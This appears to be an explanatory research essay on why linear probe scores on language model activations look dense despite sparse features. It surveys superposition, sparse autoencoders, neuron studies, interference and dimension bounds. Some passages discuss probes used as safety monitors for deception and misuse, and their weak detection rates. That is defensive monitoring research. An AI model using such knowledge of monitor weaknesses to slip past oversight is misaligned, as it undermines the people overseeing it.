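# Why linear probe scores are dense when language model features are thought to be sparse

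## Sparse features, linear probes and three meanings of "dense"

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack, from the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers train probes to find out what a model represents and where. Companies have also begun to use them as monitors, because a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Google DeepMind has deployed probes for cyber misuse on Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

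Many of the same researchers think that a language model represents a very large number of concepts, only a few of which are active at any point in a text. Yet a deception probe gives a number on every word, often a middling one, when one might expect it to give nothing on nearly every word if deception is absent there.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of d numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). Each of these two parts adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

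A token's activation at a layer is the vector the model has computed for it at that point, usually the current value of the residual stream. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so each token has about 80 activations. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at a full stop can hold a good deal about the sentence before it.

### Many features, few at a time

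A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The field has no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the word to properties that most people would recognise, while Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, want to include properties that no human yet understands. On either view a feature is a hypothesis about the model, since no tool can simply list the features a model has.

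The linear representation hypothesis says how features make up an activation x:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zⱼ is how strongly feature j is present on this token, with zero meaning absent, and aⱼ is its feature direction, the vector that the model adds when the feature is active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim above from a stronger one, that a weighted sum of the entries of x is enough to recover each zⱼ. Linear probes depend on the stronger claim, at least for the concept they target.

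In superposition, a model stores more features than the activation has dimensions (m greater than d). At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A model can therefore store far more than d features if their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

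Features must be rare for this to work because their directions overlap, so each active feature adds a little to what one reads along the others' directions. This is called interference. It is small when a few features are active, but hundreds can produce enough to swamp the reading. Garg and colleagues quantify the trade-off for a linear readout that must recover every feature to within a fixed error. If at most k features are active on any input, the number of dimensions required grows roughly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of m, the number of stored features. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore takes about four times the dimensions, while doubling the number stored takes only slightly more dimensions.

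"Sparse", then, is a claim about the zⱼ: on any one token, nearly all of them are zero.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can observe the zⱼ directly. The usual way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a one-layer language model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled the method up to a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

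f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

For each dictionary entry, the encoder computes a pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant. The function σ then sets most of these values to exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that entry's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping the number of nonzero values low, either through a penalty or through the choice of σ.

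A latent is one entry of the dictionary, and its value on a token is the corresponding number in f. A latent may match a feature, part of a feature, or nothing the model uses.

Three versions of σ are common:

- ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- JumpReLU replaces everything below a learned positive threshold with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.
- TopK keeps the k largest values on the token and replaces the others with zero.

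The choice of activation function matters for small positive values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always below zero, when the feature is absent. A ReLU keeps those low positive values as false detections, and a JumpReLU removes them. TopK also removes small values, but it makes whether a latent is active depend on the other latents' values. For that reason, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained an SAE on GPT-4o with TopK, keeping 64 latents per token, and then replaced TopK with a JumpReLU when they used the latents for classification. They set the JumpReLU's threshold so that the average number of active latents stayed the same.

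Other SAEs are less strict. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B with 16,384 latents, of which 408, or about 2.5%, are active on an average token. The rest are exactly zero. Those zeros come from σ and the training procedure, so they do not by themselves prove that the model's own features are sparse.

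### Linear probes, thresholds and error rates

A linear probe gives each token a score

s = w·x + b

where w, the probe direction, holds one weight for each entry of the activation and b is a constant. This is the same formula as a latent's pre-activation. The probe simply has no σ after it, so nothing turns small scores into zeros.

To train a probe, researchers collect activations from positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative examples, which do not. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities are as close as possible to 1 on the positives and 0 on the negatives. A simpler method sets w to the mean difference, the average positive activation minus the average negative one. Neither method trains the probe to give scores of zero. Under logistic regression, a score of zero means a probability of one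 half, where the probe is least certain.

The token score is the number s for a single token, before any threshold is applied. A monitor usually needs one score for a whole prompt or conversation, so it uses a pooling rule to combine the token scores. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested takes the mean. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared the mean with the maximum, the last token's score, the highest average over a sliding window, and two weighted averages.

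The decision threshold is the value above which the probe counts as having detected the concept. It determines the false positive rate, which is the share of negative examples that score above it, and the false negative rate, which is the share of positive examples that do not. Raising the threshold can lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate, but never the reverse. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the two rates on held-out data, with the heaviest weight on false positives from harmless traffic.

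Firing frequency is the share of tokens on which a probe's score is above its threshold or, for an SAE, on which a latent is above zero. It can be computed without labels.

Papers on probes most often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC even if it scores far from zero on every example. It can also have a high AUROC and still miss many positive examples at a strict threshold. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.91 for probes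 that detect high-stakes conversations, yet their best probe caught only 43% of those conversations at a false positive rate of 1%.

### What "dense" can mean

The sentence "The waiter said bonjour and brought us two coffees." has ten tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. Suppose we have a logistic-regression probe for French words, with its threshold at zero, and an SAE latent that fires on French words. The values below are invented.

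| Token | Probe score | Probability from the score | Latent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −2.1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| waiter | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| said | −0.9 | 0.29 | 0 |
| bonjour | 3.8 | 0.98 | 5.2 |
| and | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| brought | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0 |
| us | −1.3 | 0.21 | 0 |
| two | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| coffees | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0 |
| . | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0 |

Most people would call the probe column dense and the latent column sparse. They could have three different things in mind.

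One observation is that all ten scores are nonzero, while the latent is zero on nine tokens. This is the weakest of the three, because a sum of thousands of products plus a constant will almost never be exactly zero, whatever the text is about. The zero point is also a convention, since a different b would move it.

Another meaning of "dense" is that the probe fires frequently. It is above its threshold on "waiter", "bonjour", "and" and "coffees", which gives it a firing frequency of 40%, compared with 10% for the latent. This frequency depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold were 2 instead of 0, the probe would fire only on "bonjour". Researchers who study SAEs usually mean frequent firing when they call a latent dense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sets the cutoff at 10% of tokens. In one dictionary of about 131,000 latents that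 Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, fewer than 0.06% of the latents exceeded that level.

The last meaning is that the scores are graded. "Bonjour" is the only French word, yet the scores of the other nine tokens range from −2.1 to 1.1. Changing the threshold or the constant would not narrow that range. Real probes also give graded scores. Bajwa and Poesio colour each token of a model's answer by its deception score, and McKenzie and colleagues colour the tokens of high-stakes prompts in the same way. In one of their examples, "money" and "launder" get the highest scores and the surrounding words get lower ones.

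These properties can occur separately. Suppose a probe fires when its score is above zero, and it gives −3 to every English word and +3 to every French one. On English text, its scores would all be nonzero, but they would not be graded and the probe would never fire. On a French novel, it would correctly fire on nearly every token. A probe whose scores varied between −6 and −1 would have graded scores but would never fire.

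With these distinctions the puzzle becomes more exact. Putting the sum for x into the formula for the score gives

s = b + z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂) + … + zₘ(w·aₘ)

In the simplest version of the sparse picture, w is perpendicular to every feature direction except the one for French, so all the other terms are zero. The score is then exactly b on every token that is not French, and it rises above b on French tokens by an amount that depends on how strongly the feature is active. This accounts for some variation among French tokens, but it doesn't explain why scores vary among tokens where French seems to be absent, or why the probe fires on some of them.

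At least one assumption in the simple version must therefore be wrong. Perhaps w is not perpendicular to the other directions, or the feature is active more often than the labels suggest, or the probe has learned some other property. We can test each explanation by asking which kind of density it can produce: nonzero scores, frequent firing or graded values. The constant b, for example, can produce the first two without the third. It can make every score nonzero and, if it is large enough, push every token over a threshold of zero, but it cannot make "coffees" score higher than "two".

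## How well each half of the puzzle is supported

The puzzle has two premises: only a few features are active on a given token, and probe scores are dense. Researchers have done a good deal of work to test the first but have published much less on the second, although the second looks easier to check.

### Sparse latents and sparse features

SAEs are the most familiar evidence for sparse features, but their training forces most latents to be zero. A TopK SAE with k set to 64 has 64 active latents on every token, whether the model had 5 active features or 5,000, and even if the activations were random noise. With a sparsity penalty, the number of active latents is less predictable, but the researcher still controls it through the size of the penalty.

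The reconstruction error is more informative. A few latents can rebuild a vector accurately if it is a sum of a few directions, but not if it lacks that structure. We can therefore compare the error on a model's activations with the error on other data. Even if the error is lower on the activations, some doubt remains, because SAEs never rebuild activations perfectly and the missing part may not be sparse.

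An early comparison of this kind came from Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They used sparse coding, an older method with the same goal as an SAE but no encoder. An optimiser searches directly for a dictionary of directions, and for a set of weights on each activation, that together minimise

(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the weights)

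The weights cannot be negative, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero.

Deng and colleagues then tried several ways to measure how sparse the result was. Counting the nonzero weights gave too high a number on synthetic data, where the true number of active features was known. The final value of the objective could not be used to compare layers, because it changes when all the activations grow by the same factor. Two other measures worked better. The average coefficient norm is the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight. The normalised loss is similar but adds a penalty for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If four features are active at equal strength and the reconstruction is perfect, both measures equal 4. On synthetic data, both stayed close to the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also separated three sparse datasets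 from three that were not sparse.

The language models in the study were small: four versions of BERT (a model that reads a whole passage at once instead of generating text), three TinyStories models, and several from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. In all of them, the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) were much sparser than random Gaussian vectors. Deng and colleagues also tested every layer of the BERT models on Wikipedia abstracts. All layers counted as sparse, but sparsity was highest in the embeddings, fell in the middle layers, and rose again in the last ones. They suggest that the model detects more and more high-level features as it goes deeper, then keeps only those it needs for its prediction.

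This is evidence for the sparse picture, but it has two limits that matter for probes. First, both measures barely count weak features. Suppose that on some token one feature has a weight of 10 and a hundred others have weights of 0.05. The weights add up to 15, so the average coefficient norm is 1.5 and the token counts as very sparse, even though 101 features are active. A probe's score includes all 101 contributions in full.

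The other limit is that, according to the paper, its measures may fail when the true number of features is much larger than the number of dimensions, because sparse data then starts to look Gaussian. Models in superposition are in roughly that situation. This error would tend to hide sparsity, so it does not undermine the positive result, but it makes the exact numbers hard to trust.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

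*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, as its baseline. This is a harder standard than Gaussian noise, which is easy to beat.

They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three randomised versions. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance, and in the third they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the word "Tuesday" had no consistent representation. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, with 32 active latents per token.

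The latents were scored by automated interpretability. A language model is given texts on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation of what the latent detects. The model is then given new examples with some tokens marked, and uses the explanation to predict whether the latent fires on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these predictions.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised models were also much closer to the trained one than to the control on the usual measures of reconstruction quality. The result depends on model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer models.

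So a high interpretability score shows that a short description predicts where an SAE latent fires, but not that the model learned the feature. A latent that fires only on the token "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and an SAE can find one even in a random network, because the network still gives "Tuesday" its own consistent vector. The sparsity here comes from the text, since each position holds one token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Heap and colleagues think random networks may either preserve this sparse structure or amplify it, and they leave open which.

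One clear difference was that latents in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range of distinct tokens, as one would expect of latents for abstract concepts, while latents in the randomised models tended to stay tied to one token or a few at every depth. Training therefore adds something that the standard scores miss. However, the paper describes its measure as only a rough guide to abstractness, and the concepts that safety teams probe for are all abstract.

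It is also unclear how rare abstract concepts are. Heap and colleagues point out that a word like "serendipitous" seldom appears in text, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare on the board. The concept "this conversation is high-stakes" may be closer to the knight fork, because although it is absent from most conversations, it could be present on every token of those where it applies.

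### Selective neurons

Some newer evidence does not use learned dictionaries. Inside each multi-layer perceptron, the model expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and projects the result back down to d dimensions. The numbers in the longer list are the activations of the layer's neurons. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on studying neurons one at a time because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

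In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for a simple grammatical task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The parents" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "are" than "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the top ones as they were, and fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the difference almost perfectly. SAE latents did no better. When they instead fixed those 200 neurons and left the rest alone, the difference almost disappeared.

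This is stronger evidence than an interpretability score because it comes from intervening on the model. But the experiment tested which neurons matter for one choice, with the remaining neurons held at their averages, which are generally not zero. It doesn't show how many neurons are active on a token.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire gave the boldest reading of the neuron evidence in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition and that most neurons make sense on their own. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", since they can do different things. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages,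 he notes, depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". The essay drew both praise and scepticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

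A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

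"Sparse" has a looser meaning here than it does for an SAE. The nonlinear function in these models multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, so its output is zero only when its input is zero. Nearly every neuron therefore has a nonzero activation on nearly every token, just as a probe has a nonzero score. Tigges and colleagues call the neurons sparse because removing the weak activations barely affects the model's performance. By that standard, many small scores aren't enough to make a probe dense.

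The number of neurons that do matter is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure had left out a sub-network that processes every token. When it is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

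*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, from Anthropic's fellows programme) examines what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even if each neuron is readable, the model spreads a single fact over many of them.

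The "John" neuron would pass a test for a single output but fail a test for related inputs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes the general point that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and a unit can meet one without meeting another. We should therefore be careful about combining the results of these neuron studies. Arora and colleagues measured effects on a task, Cammarata judged what neurons are for, and Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs. All three found more order in neurons than the field expected, but none of them counted the features active on a token.

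### From selective neurons to a dense residual stream

Even if most neurons are selective, probe scores could still be dense, because probes usually take the residual stream as input rather than neuron activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. In a typical large model, the stream has a few thousand entries, while hundreds of thousands of neurons write to it. Many neurons must therefore share each entry.

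A small example shows the effect. It has a residual stream with two entries and four neurons that each fire on one kind of token. When they fire, neurons A, B, C and D add the vectors (2, −1), (−1, 2), (1, 1) and (−2, −1) to the stream. A probe for French words has weights (2, −1) and no constant.

| Token | A | B | C | D | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
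| Food word | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Money word | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each neuron is zero on three of the four tokens, while every entry of the residual stream is nonzero on all four. The probe ranks the French word first, but its scores for the other tokens range from −4 to 1. No choice of weights would fix this, because only (0, 0) gives the other three tokens the same score, and a probe with those weights can't distinguish the French word from them.

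Arora and colleagues have evidence that something similar happens in a real model. They tried building circuits from neurons and from the individual entries of the multi-layer perceptron's output. The output is a projection of the neuron activations, so it contains no new information, but circuits built from its entries needed roughly 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons. They suggest that neurons are a natural set of units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, whereas no part of the model acts on the output entries separately.

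The sparse structure is still there after the projection. Someone who knew all the neurons' output vectors could search for the few that explain a given activation, and an SAE is trained to do roughly that. A linear probe instead takes one weighted sum, which includes everything that has a component along the probe's direction.

Weak neuron activations also matter more for a probe than for the model. Tigges and colleagues showed that removing them barely worsens the model's predictions. But those activations still write to the residual stream, so they can move a probe's score. This is probably one reason a model can look sparse when researchers measure its loss and dense when they look at probe scores.

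In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tried to detect harmful text by reading neurons directly. They chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, without labelled data. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels gave those classifiers an advantage, but the result is still what we would expect if the evidence for "harmful" is spread over more neurons than a person would pick out.

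### Published token scores

The evidence on the density side is thinner. It consists mainly of coloured text, with each token shaded by its probe score.

The deception study by Bajwa and Poesio includes one such heatmap, which covers a single pair of examples. The model gives the same answer word for word in both, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be deceptive. Since the words are identical, any difference in colour must come from the context. The heatmap is therefore a good demonstration that a token's score depends on more than the token itself, but it is weak evidence about density, for several reasons.

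The heatmap colours only the tokens of the answer, and the training examples for deception have a median of six such tokens. It shows scores rescaled by their spread, which makes any set of unequal scores look graded, however small the original differences were. The instruction to deceive applies to the whole answer, so a high score on every token of the deceptive version might be correct. The heatmap includes no ordinary text, where deception is plainly absent.

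Bajwa and Poesio shifted the training activations to have a mean of zero and gave their logistic-regression probe no constant, so an activation equal to the training average scores zero. Half of the training examples were deceptive, so a score of zero means "average for the training data" rather than "no deception".

The design of those examples comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and scored each answer by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. Bajwa and Poesio report that the logistic-regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, while their own best probe, on a smaller model, reached 0.706. These figures are for whole answers, and many patterns of token scores could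 produce them. An answer whose three tokens score 2, 2 and 2 has the same average as one whose tokens score 6, 0 and 0. A probe could separate honest and deceptive answers perfectly while giving every token a middling score.

A heatmap can also mislead if it includes tokens unlike those the probe was trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes probes fitted only to the last token of each text. Using the same directions to score every token and keeping the highest score made detection worse. Activations at earlier tokens have different averages and spreads, so a direction that works at the end of a text may give scores in the middle that have little to do with the concept.

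*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) provides a different kind of token-level evidence. Popovič and Färber trained probes to recognise which relation a sentence expresses, such as a bridge crossing a river. The probe makes one decision per sentence, at the position just before the model writes the second name. Its inputs are the contributions of attention heads, each of which is a sum over earlier tokens, so they could split the probe's decision exactly into a share for each earlier token, which they call the TokenScore.

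They then compared these shares with a simple measure of how characteristic each word is of the relation. If the probe relied on keywords, both measures should rank the tokens in a similar order. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.095 and 0.115 across four models. Slightly less than half of the positive evidence fell on words characteristic of the relation. Keywords appeared to cause only 5–8% of the probes' mistakes.

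It would be easy to read too much into these numbers. A TokenScore is a token's share in one decision, whereas a token score in a heatmap is a separate decision about that token. The low correlation may also be partly due to a noisy yardstick, since the authors worked out which words were characteristic from only five examples of each relation. What the study does support is that a score at one position can draw on many earlier tokens, including words that have no obvious link to the concept. If this also holds for other probes, we should not expect their scores to be high only on the words a human reader would underline. (Some probes do depend on a handful of telltale tokens, usually because of how researchers built the training data.)

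The most useful study would simply run a probe over a large sample of ordinary text and plot the distribution of all its token scores. A brief search found no such study.

The three kinds of density are not equally well supported. Scores are almost never exactly zero, which follows from the arithmetic. It is nearly as certain that scores are graded, because activations differ from token to token and will almost always differ along the probe direction too. Even a random direction would give graded scores. But the claims that probes fire often on ordinary text, and that their scores vary widely where the concept is absent, rest on a few examples that researchers picked for display.

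The closest thing to a measurement comes from whole conversations between real people and an AI assistant, on which Bajwa and Poesio tested their high-stakes probes. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the low-stakes conversations, their logistic-regression probe with mean pooling flagged only 5.1% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 86.2% on held-out data similar to its training set. The scores of the two groups must therefore overlap heavily near the top. This suggests that a probe can give quite high scores to text without the concept, at least when that text is unlike its training data. But averaging hides how the scores vary within a conversation, and some of the labels, which came from GPT-4o, may be wrong.

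In practice, the size of the variation matters. For any probe, one could measure the standard deviation of its scores on tokens where the concept is absent, and compare it with the gap between the average scores of tokens with and without the concept. In the invented French example from the previous section, the standard deviation is about 1 and the gap is about 4.2, so the scores are graded but "bonjour" still stands out. If the gap were 0.5, the same variation would make "bonjour" hard to distinguish from other tokens. It would make sense to compute the same ratio for random directions, because a probe's scores are informative only to the extent that they separate tokens better than an arbitrary direction would. Heap and colleagues tested random networks for the same reason.

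## Interference: why an unthresholded score is almost never zero

Even if a model's features are sparse and a probe targets exactly one of them, the probe's scores will vary on tokens where that feature is absent, because other active features contribute to the scores. The amount of variation depends mainly on how many features are active at once and whether their directions are related to the probe's.

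### Signal and interference

Garg and colleagues write bᵢ for the direction of the probe that targets feature i. This is the vector w from before. Without the constant, the sum given earlier for the score splits into two parts:

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where Σ runs over every feature j other than i. The first part is the signal. If we scale the probe so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the signal equals the strength of the target feature. The second part is the interference. Each active feature adds its own strength multiplied by its overlap with the probe direction, so a positive overlap inflates the score and a negative one deflates it. Inactive features add nothing. With k other features active, the interference has only k terms, even if the model stores millions of features.

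A few active features are enough to make the score nonzero. When the target is absent, the score is exactly zero only if every active feature is perpendicular to the probe or if their contributions cancel. If a model stores far more features than it has dimensions, the feature directions typically span the whole space, so no probe direction is perpendicular to all of them. Real activations are also not perfect sums of features, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds a third term for the remainder, which can also change the score.

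Interference depends on the overlap between the probe and the other features, which can be zero even when the features themselves overlap. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so that they overlap by 0.6. A probe that used the cat direction would score 0.6 on a happy text with no cats, but the probe (1, −0.75) scores 1 on "cat" and exactly 0 on "happy". Garg and colleagues construct a set of features whose directions are all nearly parallel, yet a linear probe can read each one.

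But the probe (1, −0.75) has a length of 1.25, so it picks up 25% more interference from features in random directions than a probe of length 1. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the probes and feature directions have lengths close to 1 and the errors are small, each probe must point nearly the same way as its feature. Trained probes often avoid interference from a few troublesome features, but they can't avoid interference from all of them.

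### Scores before and after a threshold

An SAE latent's pre-activation is the same kind of weighted sum, so it also contains interference until σ removes the small values. The table below continues the French example with invented pre-activations for the latent. The threshold is 1.5 for the latent and 2 for the probe.

| Token | Latent before threshold | Latent after threshold | Probe before threshold | Probe after threshold |
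|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiter | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| bonjour | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| and | −0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| two | −1.2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| coffees | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Probe scores and latent values are equally dense before thresholding, and thresholding makes both equally sparse. People who contrast dense probes with sparse latents usually compare a raw probe score with a latent value that has already been thresholded, so part of the mismatch disappears when they compare both at the same stage.

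*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a simple model of the effect of a threshold. When a feature is off, interference from other features gives the reading along its direction a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the feature is on, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A ReLU with a threshold of 0 keeps half of the readings from tokens where the feature is off. A threshold of 1 keeps about 16% of them and removes only about 2% of the readings from tokens where the feature is on.

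The paper says that nobody had tested this model empirically, but it reports a pattern consistent with it. Along interpretable directions, strong activations usually have one clear meaning, while those near zero are very noisy.

As Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain, lowering a latent's constant can also remove a ReLU's false detections, but it shrinks every true activation as well, and the SAE needs accurate values to rebuild x. A monitor doesn't have this problem because its decisions only depend on which side of the threshold a score falls. Lowering b by 1 therefore has exactly the same effect on those decisions as raising the threshold by 1.

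Some of the mismatch between probe scores and SAE latents remains even when both have a threshold. SAE training favors latents that are zero on most tokens. A logistic-regression probe's usual cut-off of zero suits training data in which perhaps half the examples are positive. That cut-off may be far too low for ordinary text, where the concept is much rarer.

### How many dimensions linear probes need

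A model might be able to arrange its features so that interference is always small, and Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions this would take. They distinguish linear representation, the weaker claim described earlier that activations are sums of feature directions, from linear accessibility, the stronger claim that linear probes can recover each feature's strength. Elhage and colleagues had written that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", but accessibility is a much stronger requirement.

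A nonlinear method can recover the features with relatively few dimensions. Basis pursuit, for example, picks the combination of feature strengths with the smallest total strength among those that produce x exactly. If at most k of the m stored features are active, a result from compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) guarantees exact recovery with a number of dimensions d of order k log(m/k).

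For linear probes, Garg and colleagues require that all m scores be within a fixed error ε of the true strengths for every combination of up to k active features. They prove that d of order k² log m is enough, and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). The two bounds nearly match, so reading features linearly requires d to be roughly k times larger than reading them nonlinearly does.

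*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates this gap for a million concepts with 100 active at once. By this estimate, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096, enough only for nonlinear recovery. These figures are rough because the paper sets the unknown constant factors in the formulas to 1. The lower bound as Garg and colleagues state it also assumes that the number of stored features, m, is large compared with k³, where k is the number active at once. For k = 100 and an error of 0.5, m must be at least 20 million, more than the million in this example.

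The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the chance that they overlap by more than a given amount falls exponentially with d. With d of order k² log m, we can choose m directions so that no two overlap by more than ε/k. Each feature's direction then serves as its probe. Since at most k features are active and each adds at most ε/k, the total interference is at most ε.

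The other half of the proof shows that with too few dimensions, some combination of features must break the probes:

1. Put all the overlaps in an m-by-m table, with the overlap between probe i and feature j in row i and column j. Every entry on the diagonal must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. The table's rank, which is the number of independent rows, is at most d.
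2. A theorem by Noga Alon says that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too low, some entry off the diagonal must therefore be larger than ε/k in size.
3. The same argument applies to any large enough subset of the features, so every such subset contains a pair that interferes.
4. Now draw a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of this kind, implies that there must be many lines. Some probe must therefore get interference from at least 2k features.
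5. Of those 2k overlaps, at least k have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features pushes the score past ε, even though the target feature is absent.

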